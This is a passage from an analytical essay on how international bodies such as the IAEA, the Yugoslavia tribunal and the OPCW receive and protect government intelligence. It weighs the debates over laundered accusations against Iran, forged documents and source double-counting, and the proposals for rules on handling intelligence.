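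Carnegie and Carson's interviews suggest that leaks were rare at the international organizations they studied, partly because governments gave sensitive material only to small groups of vetted staff. They also found that small, specialized bodies kept secrets better than the large United Nations. One interviewee admitted that members of his organization expected a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems. The members still found the arrangement useful because it kept everyone else out. This evidence is fairly weak, since officials have reason to vouch for their own security and successful spying may go undetected.

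Members could avoid relying on donated intelligence by letting the organization run its own spies. Carnegie and Carson think this will remain very rare. Governments regard intelligence as central to their survival, would have to pay for the new service, and would worry that it might one day investigate them.

Still, almost half of international organizations have a process for handling sensitive information, by Carnegie and Carson's count. The International Monetary Fund, for example, classifies documents about banks at three levels. Their sample covered 106 organizations, according to *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review of their book in *Ethics & International Affairs*. The reviewer wanted to know more about how these systems differ, what they cost, and whether some suit certain organizations better than others.

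### The trade-off in numbers

Simple arithmetic can illustrate what the channel has to achieve, though the notation is not Carnegie and Carson's. Let B be the incrimination benefit and A the adaptation cost, measured on the same scale, and let silence be worth zero. Going public is then worth B − A. If the state goes through an organization, it keeps a share q of the benefit and bears a share r of the cost, so the channel is worth qB − rA.

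Suppose that going public would bring a state a benefit (B) of 10 and a loss (A) of 14. Going public is then worth −4, so the state stays silent. If the organization preserves 80 per cent of the benefit (q = 0.8) and reduces the loss to 20 per cent of its size (r = 0.2), the confidential channel is worth 8 − 2.8 = 5.2, so the state shares its intelligence.

The value of q depends mainly on how much other governments believe the organization, and r on how well it keeps secrets. Scrubbing also lowers r, but it usually lowers q so much that little benefit remains. The channel can be better than silence even if the organization is imperfect in both respects. If q is 0.8, the channel is better as long as r stays below about 0.57. If r is 0.2, it is better as long as q exceeds 0.28.

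| Situation | B | A | q | r | Going public | Using the organization | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's violation, sound organization | 10 | 14 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −4 | 5.2 | Organization |
| Organization that leaks | 10 | 14 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −4 | −0.4 | Silence |
| Organization that few governments believe | 10 | 14 | 0.25 | 0.2 | −4 | −0.3 | Silence |
| Source already exposed | 10 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 9 | 7.8 | Going public |
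| Ally's violation | −10 | 14 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −24 | −10.8 | Silence |

When the violator is an ally, exposing the violation hurts the state that reveals it, so B is negative and the state would not want to disclose it even with perfect secrecy.

A government can also benefit from accusing a rival of something the rival did not do, and a secure channel makes that easier too. The argument for the channel therefore depends heavily on whether the organization's experts can tell true accusations from false ones.

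### Evidence from the IAEA

If the theory is right, an organization that improves its protection of intelligence should receive more of it, especially about the suppliers' rivals. Violations should then become less common, because would-be violators have more reason to expect to be caught. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) tested both predictions on the IAEA.

Carnegie and Carson assembled new data on intelligence disclosures to the IAEA and examined the full set of nuclear proliferation cases. Their *Replication Data for: The Disclosure Dilemma* draws on documents from the CIA's public reading room, the IAEA, the US National Archives and two research collections in Washington. Their book, which includes a version of the same study, compares organizations before and after a change in their confidentiality systems. The IAEA's system changed in the early 1990s, after the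 discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme. Carnegie and Carson concluded that stronger protection led to more intelligence sharing and to fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

The increase in sharing is easy to believe. Before 1991 the IAEA barely acknowledged receiving intelligence, and a few years later the Director General was displaying American satellite images to the Board. But the increase is hard to measure. Officials who had to deny receiving tips were unlikely to record them, so the earlier figures may be too low. Many recent handovers are probably still classified, which would make the later figures too low as well.

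It is also hard to know how much of the increase in sharing was due to secrecy. The IAEA became willing to use intelligence at about the same time as it became better at protecting it, and that willingness alone may have led governments to share more.

The decline in suspected facilities matters more to the argument but is harder to attribute. If better protection caused it, the channel benefits everyone who wants the rules to hold, not only the governments that use it against their rivals. But other changes in the same years could also have caused it. Carnegie and Carson observe in other work that the end of the Cold War left the United States as the only superpower and made it easier to organize joint pressure on violators. The Gulf War prompted major reforms of the nuclear rules, and inspectors gained wider access under the Additional Protocol of 1997. Carnegie and Carson try to control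 for competing explanations, but changes that affected a single organization within a few years of one another are difficult to separate. Fewer suspected facilities could also mean that some states had become better at hiding them.

### Evidence from the Yugoslavia tribunal

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which the UN Security Council created in 1993, gives a clearer view of how the channel works because it published its rules and many of its arguments about them. The American government had helped set up and fund the tribunal, but in the mid-1990s it refused to share what it knew about the links between top leaders and the atrocities. The chief prosecutor soon complained that the lack of evidence would prevent indictments.

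Governments cooperated with the prosecutor on the basis of Rule 70, which the judges expanded in October 1994 to cover confidential information from governments and other outsiders. ICTY's *Decision on the Interpretation and Application of Rule 70* (2002) sets out how it worked. If a government gave information in confidence and the prosecutor used it only to find new evidence, the prosecutor could not reveal the information or its origin without that government's consent. For example, investigators could use a satellite photograph to find a grave, then present what they dug up without mentioning the photograph.

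A year later the judges added protections for governments that agreed to let their material appear in court. The prosecutor had to show the material to the accused beforehand, but the judges could not order the government to produce anything further and could not make its witness answer a question he declined on grounds of confidentiality. They could still exclude the evidence if using it would make the trial unfair.

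The judges in the trial of Slobodan Milošević, the former Yugoslav president, had to consider the limits of the rule. The prosecutor wanted an official to testify, from a government that the public version of the decision does not name. In July 2002 the trial judges held that Rule 70 did not cover the official, partly because the prosecutor could have found him without help. They gave him similar protection anyway, but the government appealed. It argued that governments would no longer trust the tribunal if judges could remove the rule's protection after a government had handed over information, and that the decision made Rule 70 "a dead letter".

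The appeals judges ruled in the government's favour in October. They held that a court could ask only whether the supplier had really provided the information in confidence, and that the prosecutor's word might settle the question. In a later order, ICTY judges accepted the conditions the United States had placed on a witness and allowed two American officials to sit in the courtroom while he testified.

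Carnegie and Carson (2020), in *War Crimes*, used archives and interviews to study American intelligence disclosures to the tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda. They found that confidentiality brought in a considerable amount of intelligence and increased arrests and indictments "when the United States had a political interest in prosecuting the case". Their best-known example is the indictment of Milošević in May 1999.

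The timing of the handover shows how much that political interest mattered. By April 1999, Rule 70 had protected governments' information for more than four years, yet The New York Times reported that the tribunal still lacked information about the Yugoslav high command that only governments could supply. The United States and Britain promised to provide it that month, while NATO was bombing Yugoslavia. The rule made it safer for them to share the information, but the war gave them a much stronger reason to want Milošević in court.

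*Standards of Admissibility for U.S. Intelligence as Evidence in International Criminal Proceedings* (Ripley, 2025) found that later tribunals copied or adapted the rules the Yugoslavia tribunal had used to seek American intelligence. Ripley interviewed David Crane, the first chief prosecutor of the Special Court for Sierra Leone. Although Crane had been a lawyer for the US Defense Intelligence Agency, he said that US intelligence agencies gave him nothing because "it was not in the interest of the US".

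### What states choose to withhold

Carnegie and Carson do not claim that confidentiality solves this problem. They write that governments can "turn the spigot of sensitive information on and off" and so influence whom an organization investigates. A state with proof against a friend has little reason to share it, and outsiders usually cannot know what it has held back. Better protection may even worsen the imbalance, because it encourages disclosures about rivals but not about friends. In *Nuclear Proliferation*, the book's chapter on the IAEA, Carnegie and Carson (2020) acknowledge that the channel gives well-informed states "a subtle form of influence".

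According to *Briefly Noted*, the United States supplies the most intelligence to the IAEA, so the agency has paid more attention to countries like Iran than to American allies like Pakistan. The comparison is a little unfair to the IAEA, because Pakistan never joined the NPT. It therefore never accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material, and inspectors have much less right to follow up a tip there. But even if Pakistan were a poor example, countries that supply intelligence would still have an incentive to protect their friends.

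The same incentive was at work in the United Nations' peacekeeping department, which set up an Information and Research unit in 1993 to draw on members' intelligence services. Ripley describes a report in which the unit asked why American security reports on eastern Zaire had not discussed who controlled the region's minerals. American firms were later accused of making lucrative deals with the rebels there. American agencies also appear to have given the UN false information about how many refugees remained in the camps after rebel attacks.

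Courts cannot easily fill such gaps by demanding what a government has withheld. Dragoljub Ojdanić, a Yugoslav general on trial at the tribunal, sought intercepted communications for his defence, and the trial judges ordered that they be handed over. *Prosecutor v. Milutinović et al* records that the appeals judges set the order aside in May 2006 at the request of the United States and NATO. Confidentiality had encouraged governments to volunteer evidence to the prosecutor, but a defendant had no comparable way to obtain evidence that governments preferred to withhold.

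A government that supports a rule may have reasons besides loyalty to friends for hiding another state's violation of it. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) that publicizing a violation can lead other states to commit it too. Neighbours who learn that a country is building a bomb may want one for protection. States further away may conclude that the rule is weaker than they thought and that breaking it would do less damage to their reputations.

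They model this idea as a game with three players: a violator, an enforcer that can see the violation, and another state that learns of it only if the enforcer reveals it. The enforcer hides the violation only if revealing it would not make the violator stop and would lead the other state to break the rule too. In all other cases, it reveals the violation.

Carnegie and Carson compared this prediction with American policy towards 13 secret nuclear programmes active after 1967. The United States concealed what it knew about five of them, in Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and Iraq before 1990. It publicized the other eight, in Brazil, Argentina, Algeria, Libya, North Korea, Taiwan, South Korea and Iraq after 1990.

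Israel is the clearest case of concealment. By 1969 American officials had concluded that Israel had a weapon and would not give it up. They feared that Egypt and Syria might ask for Soviet nuclear protection, that Arab states might eventually seek their own bombs, and that countries elsewhere might refuse to join the new NPT. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that summer that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". Nixon probably promised not to press Israel to give up its programme or join the treaty as long as Israel did not test or announce a weapon.

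Six years later, the United States did the opposite with South Korea, even though it was also an American partner. Officials worried that a South Korean bomb would alarm Japan and North Korea, but they expected Seoul to give in because it depended on American loans, arms and protection. Washington threatened to cut $225 million a year in military aid, quietly consulted the countries that might sell Seoul nuclear technology, and leaked its suspicions to the press. South Korea suspended its weapons programme in December 1976.

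All 13 cases fit the prediction, but Carnegie and Carson made the judgements on both sides of the comparison. They also define publicity broadly, counting private conversations with other governments as well as public statements and authorized leaks. They reject the simpler theory that Washington protected its friends, because Iraq and India were not American allies, but they admit that several motives could explain the silence about Pakistan.

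They also use Pakistan in their draft theory chapter to illustrate the disclosure dilemma, in which a state stays quiet for fear of exposing sensitive details. In 1978, they write, the United States withheld intelligence about Pakistan even though it recognized that publicity would help organize pressure on the country. A secure office in Vienna might have changed that decision if the United States feared for its sources, but it would not have helped much if Washington was afraid of a chain reaction or of losing a useful partner.

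Carnegie and Carson suggest that a stronger international inspectorate can reduce this kind of concealment, because many states take part in its work and its conclusions are usually more open. They think anxiety about American secrecy may even have helped expand the IAEA's powers after 1991. Concealment also undermines the enforcer's own cause, since governments that know it hides some violations can no longer be reassured when it reports none. But an inspectorate that depends on donated intelligence will still tend to investigate what its donors choose to tell it about. Carnegie and Carson count Iraq's programme before the Gulf War among the five that the United States knew about and concealed, although Blix doubted that intelligence agencies had known much about it.

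## The charge that accusations are being laundered

Critics of the confidential channel object that it replaces the accuser's name with the inspectorate's, the feature its supporters value most. The writers Yossi Melman and Meir Javedanfar used the word "launder" in a 2007 book about Iran, after interviewing American, British and Israeli officials. In a passage Porter quotes, they describe Western intelligence agencies feeding information to the IAEA through Iranian opposition groups to protect themselves and their sources.

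Porter's main example is Natanz. In August 2002 an exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced in Washington that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. Several people later told journalists that the group had got the locations from Israel. ElBaradei confirmed that the IAEA had received the exact coordinates in June, two months before the announcement. The tip was correct, since Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz.

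An accusation can therefore be both laundered and true. The critics have four complaints that would matter even if every tip were accurate: the accused state cannot examine the evidence, outsiders do not know who is accusing it, the inspectorate's name makes the accusation more credible without adding evidence, and only some states face such accusations. Porter also makes a much more serious claim, that the central documents about Iran were fakes.

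### Evidence the accused cannot examine

The Russian ambassador Berdennikov gave the fullest official version of the complaint about evidence at an IAEA symposium in Vienna. His *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2014) mainly attacked the "state-level concept", under which the Secretariat plans inspections for a country as a whole, using everything it knows about that country. Under the older system, the type of plant and the amount of nuclear material determined how much the IAEA inspected, so the same rules applied everywhere. The new approach gave more influence to the Secretariat's judgement and to whoever informed it. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a mainly Western group of "friends of safeguards" had since about 2010 been encouraging wider use of third-party information, which often came from Western intelligence services.

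Berdennikov objected that the IAEA had no mechanism to guarantee that such information was accurate or authentic. He complained that the new approach required member states to trust "the Secretariat's choice of information". He wanted the Secretariat to use outside information only if the supplier provided it officially and openly. He also wanted the Secretariat to disclose where the information came from and defend its credibility before the Board, where the accused state could answer in public.

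Iran's version of the charge is a narrower, more legal argument. Maslov and Ustinov report that when Iran rejected the intelligence papers in March 2020, it argued that the IAEA has to give reasons for any request.

The complaint is factually sound, because ElBaradei himself told the Board in 2008 that he could not give Iran copies. Getting copies would not fully solve the problem, either. Governments and companies sometimes circulate copies of a secret paper with tiny differences in punctuation, spelling or markings, so that they can trace a leaked copy to the person who held it. Intelligence services therefore retype stolen documents before sharing them widely, which removes many of the features an expert would use to authenticate them.

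Porter found an example in The Times of London, which in 2009 published what looked like a photocopy of an Iranian document about a neutron source for a weapon. A columnist for the newspaper later explained that it was a retyped version of parts of the original, because publishing the original might have alerted Iran to the source of the leak.

Iran's ambassador, Soltanieh, complained that the papers on the missile's re-entry vehicle had no security markings or receipt stamps. A senior IAEA official told Porter that this was not a "killer argument", since the suppliers could say they had removed the markings and stamps. That is reasonable, but it leaves the accused state with little basis for challenging the papers, because a retyped genuine document can look exactly like a forgery. The IAEA could have asked to inspect the originals. When Porter asked Heinonen whether it had, he replied,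 "I don't want to answer that question." By 2011 the Secretariat had at least questioned the supplier about its forensic tests.

### An accuser without a name

The day after the IAEA released its 2011 report on Iran, Sahimi (2011) complained in *The IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program* that the agency did not name any of the states that supplied the new evidence, or explain how they had obtained it or when they had passed it on. Outsiders need these details to judge an accusation, because a rival has more reason to exaggerate than a state with nothing at stake.

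ElBaradei later identified Israel as one of the unnamed sources. In Truthout's *Obama Pins Fate of Nuclear Pact on Documents From an Iranian "Curveball"*, Porter cites him as saying that Israel gave the IAEA documents directly in 2008 and 2009. Porter adds that this material included the claim about a steel explosives chamber at Parchin. Board members who knew the claim came from Israel might have asked for more proof, although the IAEA had some independent support for it.

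Concealing the source caused a similar problem with the foreign explosives expert in the report, whom journalists identified as Vyacheslav Danilenko. The IAEA's only source for the claim that he had worked in a nuclear weapons programme was one unnamed state. *IAEA's Soviet Nuclear Scientist Never Worked on Weapons* (Porter 2011) disputed the claim, and Danilenko told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that he was not a nuclear physicist. His denial is weak evidence against the claim, since a weapons programme also needs people who understand explosives. But readers of the report could not tell whether the state had seen his employment records or had guessed.

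Berdennikov also worried about what intelligence services might learn from the IAEA. A service with an unconfirmed tip can give it to the agency and use the inspectors' findings to decide whether its informant is reliable. He warned that some services might try to turn the IAEA's Department of Safeguards into "their branch".

### Were the alleged studies forged?

Porter believes that Israel forged the alleged studies and used the Mujahedin-e-Khalq (MEK), an armed Iranian exile group, to deliver them. His best witness for the delivery is Karsten Voigt, who coordinated relations with North America at the German Foreign Office. In November 2004 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, said publicly that Iran was working to combine a missile with a weapon. A few days later The Wall Street Journal quoted Voigt as saying that the information came from "an Iranian dissident group".

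In 2013 Voigt gave Porter a fuller account, published in Truthout. German intelligence officials had told Voigt that they got the papers from an occasional informant who belonged to the MEK and whom they considered "doubtful". They feared another "Curveball", the Iraqi informant whose discredited claims about mobile germ laboratories Powell had presented to the United Nations before the invasion of Iraq.

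Voigt's account contradicts the story of a German agent whose wife smuggled the files out of Iran. In one version of that story, Iran caught the agent in 2003, but Porter noticed that four of the documents described work completed in January and February 2004. Voigt's account has weaknesses too. It is second-hand, and he gave most of it nine years later, although his remark in 2004 supports part of it. It also concerns who carried the documents, not who wrote them. The MEK's involvement does not by itself make them false, since its political arm, the National Council of Resistance, had been right about Natanz. Porter links the papers to Israel through its earlier dealings with the MEK and a unit that its intelligence service, Mossad, set up in 2003 to brief journalists about Iran, but neither shows that Israel forged anything.

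Porter has better evidence in the documents themselves. His longest article on the subject lists eight signs of fraud, though several are only judgements that something was "highly implausible". The missile drawings are harder to dismiss. They show a warhead inside the Shahab-3's original nose cone, which was shaped like a dunce's cap. When Iran tested an improved missile in August 2004, its nose was shaped like a baby's bottle. Michael Elleman, lead author of a study of Iran's missiles, estimated that the redesign began two to five years before the test. By that estimate, it was under way before the earliest of the disputed warhead papers, which date from March 2003. Porter concludes that the forger drew the old nose cone because nobody outside Iran knew about the new one yet.

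Heinonen suggested to Porter that the warhead team had worked separately from the regular missile programme and had received its orders before the design changed. Porter replied that the same collection contained a March 2003 letter in which Fakhrizadeh, the head of the alleged weapons project, asked a missile organization for data. Porter's reply is good, and the nose cone is probably his best argument. But a secretive and badly coordinated programme might also produce outdated drawings.

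Another anomaly is the number "Project 5/15", which the alleged studies assigned to uranium ore processing within the secret programme. In 2008 the IAEA accepted Iranian records showing that the country's civilian atomic energy organization had used the number for an ore plant since August 1999. Porter dates the start of the alleged weapons programme to early 2002 and infers that a forger copied a real number without knowing its history. The inference is weaker if the AMAD Plan began in the late 1990s, as the IAEA later thought possible, because the plan could have taken over a civilian project and kept its number.

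Porter has given two accounts of Heinonen's response to this point. In 2010 he reported that Heinonen answered that the company had held other contracts, which the IAEA had not mentioned in its reports. He wrote that Heinonen had "admitted that he could not explain it" in *Was There Ever an Iranian Nuclear Weapons Program?*, published in The American Conservative after Israel revealed in 2018 the archive it had stolen.

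At least one document in the collection was partly genuine. It was a May 2003 letter about an industrial control system from an engineering firm to Kimia Maadan, the company named in the green salt papers. Iran confirmed that the letter was real and produced its own copy. The copy in the American collection had handwritten notes referring to the missile project's leadership, but Iran's had none. Porter thinks someone added the notes to connect an ordinary purchase with a warhead, but an Iranian official could equally have written on one copy and not the other. Examining the original might have settled the matter.

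Some people who saw the material early also doubted it. In 2005 a senior European diplomat told The New York Times, "I can fabricate that data" (quoted in Sahimi). ElBaradei said in October 2009 that there was "a major question of authenticity". Two years later the IAEA judged the missile papers too extensive and complex to be a likely forgery. Iran pointed out that electronic files are easy to manipulate and dismissed the material on the firing system as "an animation game". The size of the collection is good evidence against forgery by one person, but weaker evidence against forgery by an intelligence service with a large staff and plenty of time.

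The argument has been bitter. Porter uses former weapons inspector David Albright's interviews as evidence of the IAEA's doubts, but Albright accused him of "journalistic malfeasance and incompetence" in *In Response to Gareth Porter's Ridiculous Attack*.

Peter Jenkins, Britain's ambassador to the IAEA from 2001 to 2006, takes a more careful position. He writes in *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices* that "there is no proof that any of this information was fabricated," but he finds the lack of confidence in it reasonable because some governments had a motive to deceive. In autumn 2007 ElBaradei was close to resolving his remaining questions about Iran, which would have deprived the United States, Britain, France and Israel of a means of pressure. By early 2008, new information seemed to corroborate the alleged studies. Jenkins also mentions the Stuxnet computer worm, which sabotaged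 Iranian centrifuges, and the killing of Iranian scientists. He wonders whether states willing to do such things would have hesitated to forge documents.

His argument about motive applies only to the later material, because the original files appeared three years before the supposed temptation. A government that strongly wants to prove something may also have real evidence for it.

Israel's seizure of the nuclear archive made wholesale forgery harder to believe. Researchers from Harvard's Belfer Center went to Israel for a briefing in January 2019. In *The Iran Nuclear Archive*, Arnold, Bunn and colleagues (2019) concluded that the documents' detail and agreement with the public record made "a convincing case that the archive is real". The group admitted that it had no authentication experts or Persian speakers, had seen only what Israeli officials selected, and could not rule out exculpatory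 material elsewhere in the archive. Arnold, Bunn and colleagues (2021) were firmer in the abstract of a journal version, writing that their review "confirms" a decision by senior Iranian officials to manufacture nuclear weapons.

Iran called it "laughably absurd" that it would leave such secrets in a warehouse. Porter noticed that one of Netanyahu's slides showed the old nose cone again, and took this as further proof of forgery. Anyone who suspects Israel of writing the first set of documents will naturally distrust a second set that Israel supplied, but a forger would have had to produce some 55,000 pages and another 55,000 computer files, and fool the IAEA and the American, British and French governments, all of which received full copies. Iran has confirmed many of the names and organizations in the earlier files, and inspectors have since found uranium at undeclared sites. Someone may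 have altered or invented individual papers, but is unlikely to have invented the whole weapons programme.

### Counting one source three times

Genuine documents can still mislead governments that count them more than once. Suppose a diplomat on the Board thinks an allegation has a 20 per cent chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. A government then reports evidence for it. The diplomat believes such a report is three times as likely to appear if the allegation is true as if it is false, so the odds triple to 3 to 4, or 43 per cent. A second, independent report of the same quality triples them again to 9 to 4, or 69 per cent.

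If the second government got its information from the same source as the first, its report adds no evidence, and the probability should stay at 43 per cent. A diplomat who does not know about the shared source will put it at 69 per cent. If the IAEA then calls the allegation credible because of the two reports, and the diplomat counts its endorsement as a third report, the estimate rises to 87 per cent.

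| What the diplomat counts | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| One report | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| Two reports, treated as independent | 9 to 4 | 69% |
| Two reports and the IAEA's endorsement | 27 to 4 | 87% |

A single source has pushed the estimate 44 percentage points too high without anyone lying. The endorsement should count as separate evidence only if the inspectors have done a check that could have contradicted the original report. If they take samples at the site and find evidence as strong as that report, the two together justify an estimate of 69 per cent. The complaint about borrowed authority is therefore strong when the Secretariat has mainly compared one government's papers with another's, but weak when its own laboratory has produced the result.

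The alleged studies may be a real case of double counting. An Israeli intelligence official said that the blueprints in the collection matched documents his agency had obtained from its own source. Global Issues' *Report Ties Dubious Iran Nuclear Docs to Israel* (2009), another article by Porter, treats the match as a sign that Israel had assembled the whole collection. The match could equally mean that two services had stolen the same genuine papers. It is strong confirmation if they used separate agents, but not if one service or exile group supplied both sets.

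The match may have influenced the IAEA. Albright said in 2008 that Heinonen credited a document from a member state with convincing him that the alleged studies were genuine. According to Porter, Albright thought the state was "probably Israel". This account is third-hand, and the document may not have been one of those the Israeli official had in mind. But readers of the IAEA's reports could not check whether its "independent sources" were independent, because they would have needed the names and histories that the confidential channel is meant to hide.

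Jenkins writes that the IAEA's endorsement in its 2011 assessment persuaded members of the European Union to adopt harsh economic sanctions against Iran, and persuaded Asian states to comply with American sanctions.

### Which states face accusations

Maslov and Ustinov list six countries that the Board had reported for non-compliance by 2020: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Israel, India and Pakistan have nuclear weapons but never joined the NPT, so they face much less inspection. TRT World Research Centre's *The Watchdog on a Leash*, an opinion piece from an arm of Turkey's state broadcaster, calls this a "compliance trap", because states that join the treaty expose themselves to more scrutiny than states that stay out.

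The piece blames the IAEA for a difference that comes mostly from the treaty. It also claims that someone vetoed a 2015 proposal to inspect Israel, although no IAEA member has a veto. But the grievance is easy to understand. Israel can pass intelligence about Iran to the IAEA, while the agency cannot fully inspect Israel's own nuclear centre at Dimona. Inspectors will therefore learn more about Israel's enemies than about Israel, even if everything Israel reports is true.

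Iran made a related accusation after the Board found it in non-compliance in June 2025, saying that the United States, Britain, France and Germany were using the IAEA against it. A long-serving safeguards specialist, writing on a blog in *Iran response to IAEA Board report* (2025), found it painful to see Iran make "unjustified accusations" about the Department of Safeguards, but thought some of Iran's points "ring true".

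### Amano's answer and Ford's

The IAEA's standard reply is that it checks everything, as its Director General told Netanyahu in October 2018. *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano* added that the agency did not publicly discuss "issues related to any such information", which helps explain why the critics remain unsatisfied. They can accept that the Secretariat checks what it receives and still object that they have to take its checking on trust.

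Christopher Ford, then the US Assistant Secretary of State responsible for non-proliferation, argued that Russia's remedy would be worse than the problem. In *The Challenge and the Potential of U.S.-Russian Nonproliferation Cooperation* (2018), he accused Moscow of trying to stop the IAEA from acting on information from any source other than states' declarations and its own inspections, which he said would "blind and hobble safeguards implementation around the world".

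This is a fair description of what Berdennikov's proposal would do. Few governments would hand over secret intelligence if the Secretariat had to reveal its origin to a Board of 35 states, one of which might be the target's ally. Ford's argument is weaker against Maslov and Ustinov's milder position. They accept that the Secretariat may analyse third-party information, but want it to rely on such information only when it is ready to defend that information in open discussion with member states. Western governments dismiss this as "micromanagement". The timing of the discussion would matter a great deal, because if it came before an inspection, the suspect state would learn which building to clear of evidence.

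Russia has its own reasons to want weaker inspectorates. Ford accused Russia of protecting Syria from investigations into chemical attacks, and of using a nerve agent in 2018 to try to kill Sergei Skripal and his daughter. He also said Russia tried to discredit an IAEA database of nuclear incidents when Britain entered the 2006 polonium murder of Alexander Litvinenko in it. In 2017 Russia tried to narrow the IAEA's authority to look for weapons work in Iran. It also sells reactors to countries without requiring them to adopt the Additional Protocol.

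Ford was not neutral either. The United States had left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and was applying what it called maximum pressure to Iran. Ford (2020), in *Iranian Nuclear Safeguards Concerns and the Integrity of the IAEA Safeguards System*, wrote that in Iran's case the biggest threat to safeguards was "the regime in Tehran itself". Maslov and Ustinov treated the phrase as proof that Washington cared more about Iran than about safeguards. But Ford also complained specifically that Iran had refused inspectors access to two sites, and that complaint did not depend on his opinion of the regime.

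People without Russia's interests share much of the critics' case, so it does not depend on Russia's good faith. Jenkins and two former IAEA officials, Tariq Rauf and Robert Kelley, want the Board to adopt formal procedures for handling intelligence. Jenkins warns that without them, distrust could weaken the IAEA's standing as an impartial judge, though he admits that reconciling source protection with due process "may not be easy".

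## The case for accepting intelligence only under rules

Rauf and Kelley, who both worked at the IAEA while it was investigating Iran, want the agency to keep accepting intelligence, but under rules set by its Board. Arms Control Law's *Rauf and Kelley on the PMD Report and the IAEA Intel Problem* (2015) reproduces their recommendations. Rauf and Kelley call the lack of a transparent process "a structural weakness", because there is no established procedure for presenting a government's material to the Board or the accused state.

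In December 2012, Hibbs warned that the IAEA would seriously compromise its "technical and political credibility" unless it rigorously vetted and carefully handled material such as an Iranian graph that the Associated Press had published two weeks earlier. The AP had received the graph, which had calculations of a nuclear weapon's yield, from officials of a country critical of Iran's programme. Hibbs gathered from his contacts that the IAEA had probably already evaluated the graph, and that its staff had discussed whether it was genuine. Even if the IAEA judged a document correctly, it could lose the trust of governments that suspected it of being less strict about evidence against some countries than others. Hibbs thought a group of unwilling members might then block further improvements to safeguards.

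He also noticed how much depended on the Director General. In 2003, ElBaradei concluded that intelligence about renewed nuclear work in Iraq was not genuine, and in 2011 Amano published findings based partly on intelligence about Iran. Neither could point to rules that the member states had agreed. Hibbs's concern about credibility remains. *Implications of Strikes on Iran’s Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*, from the British defence institute RUSI, treats the Israeli and American attacks on Iran and Tehran's criticism of the IAEA as threats to the agency's credibility. The attacks make it hard to tell how much the handling of intelligence has damaged that credibility.

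### The IAEA's account of its own methods

In 2013 Amano tried to explain the state-level concept, the approach to planning inspections that Russia later attacked. Laura Rockwood, a former senior lawyer at the IAEA, called the response "decidedly vitriolic". After six technical meetings with member states, Amano sent the Board a longer explanation in August 2014. That explanation, the *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (GOV/2014/41), contains the agency's first description of how it handles third-party information.

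The IAEA wrote that such information was a very small part of what it received. This is certainly true by volume, since states send it around 700,000 entries in nuclear accounting reports every year. But volume is a poor measure of influence, because an accounting entry is unlikely to reveal a secret warhead project.

According to the IAEA, staff with the relevant expertise first assess whether a piece of information is accurate, credible and relevant to safeguards. Each country with a safeguards agreement has a "State evaluation group" at the agency, which then compares the information with everything else the agency knows. A director, a departmental committee and a quality-assurance section review the group's report. If the Secretariat decides to pursue the matter, it always approaches the state concerned first. The agency keeps the information on a separate computer network, where only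 staff who need it for their work can see it. The IAEA acknowledged that some third-party information had turned out not to be credible.

These are real safeguards against acting on a raw tip, but they leave the Secretariat a lot of discretion. Everyone who reviews the evidence works for the Secretariat. External auditors check how well it protects information but not whether it judges that information correctly.

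The IAEA also set no standard for corroboration, such as how many sources it needs or how it establishes that they are independent. It described validation as including an "internal consistency review", which a competent forger could pass. Iran had made this point in a 2008 letter quoted by a reader of Arms Control Law, arguing that forgers use real names to make their documents convincing. The IAEA's own example of an assessment involves a published article about nuclear research, where staff can check the journal's reputation and the technical results. Neither check would help much with a retyped document from an anonymous agent.

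The accused state gets few guarantees. The Secretariat promises to consult it "as appropriate", but does not promise to show it the evidence or tell it who supplied the information. The Board will be "kept informed", with no indication of how soon or in how much detail. A footnote commits the Secretariat to telling the Board about credible indications of nuclear weapons work, but the Secretariat decides which indications are credible.

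Maslov and Ustinov reasonably conclude that the document places no "clear-cut restrictions" on the Secretariat. Yousry Abushady, a former section head in the safeguards department, made a similar complaint in a comment on Jenkins's article. He wrote that a few officials' assessment should not be final, because he had seen some of them favour one side without technical grounds. Still, any agency needs some discretion to work. A strict requirement for two independent sources, for example, might stop inspectors from asking about a building that appears in a single excellent photograph.

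### Making the accuser present its case

Rauf and Kelley propose that the accusing government give its information to the Director General, who would share it with the Board. The Board would meet, hear both the accuser and the accused, and decide what to do, by consensus if possible and otherwise by vote. The United States did part of this in 1993, when it let the Secretariat show the Board satellite images of North Korea. Rauf and Kelley know of no later case.

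Their proposal resembles Russia's demand for open debate, except that the accusing government would have to defend the evidence itself, so the IAEA would no longer have to defend documents it did not write. According to the same reader of Arms Control Law, Iran suggested something similar to the Board in March 2013. Iran complained that nobody was held to account when an allegation proved baseless, and pointed to the rules on chemical weapons, which require a state to make its accusation officially.

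Rauf and Kelley use the chemical weapons rules and the procedure in the nuclear test-ban treaty as models. They describe both as a kind of hearing held before an inspection. This is roughly right for the test-ban treaty, but under the chemical weapons rules the inspection normally comes first and the argument afterwards.

### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Article IX allows any member to demand a "challenge inspection" of any place on another member's territory. Gade (2013), a former chief inspector at the OPCW, calls this right the most significant aspect of the convention.

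A government with doubts about another should first ask it for an explanation whenever possible, and the other has ten days to answer. The government with doubts can also put its question through the Executive Council, the OPCW's governing body of 41 states. But it can skip these steps and demand an inspection.

The accusing state sends its request to the Council and the Director-General at the same time, along with "all appropriate information" on which its concern is based. Article IX does not define "appropriate" or require the accusing state to identify its sources. The Director-General checks that the request is complete and starts preparing the inspection. The accused state must receive the request at least 12 hours before the inspectors are due at its point of entry.

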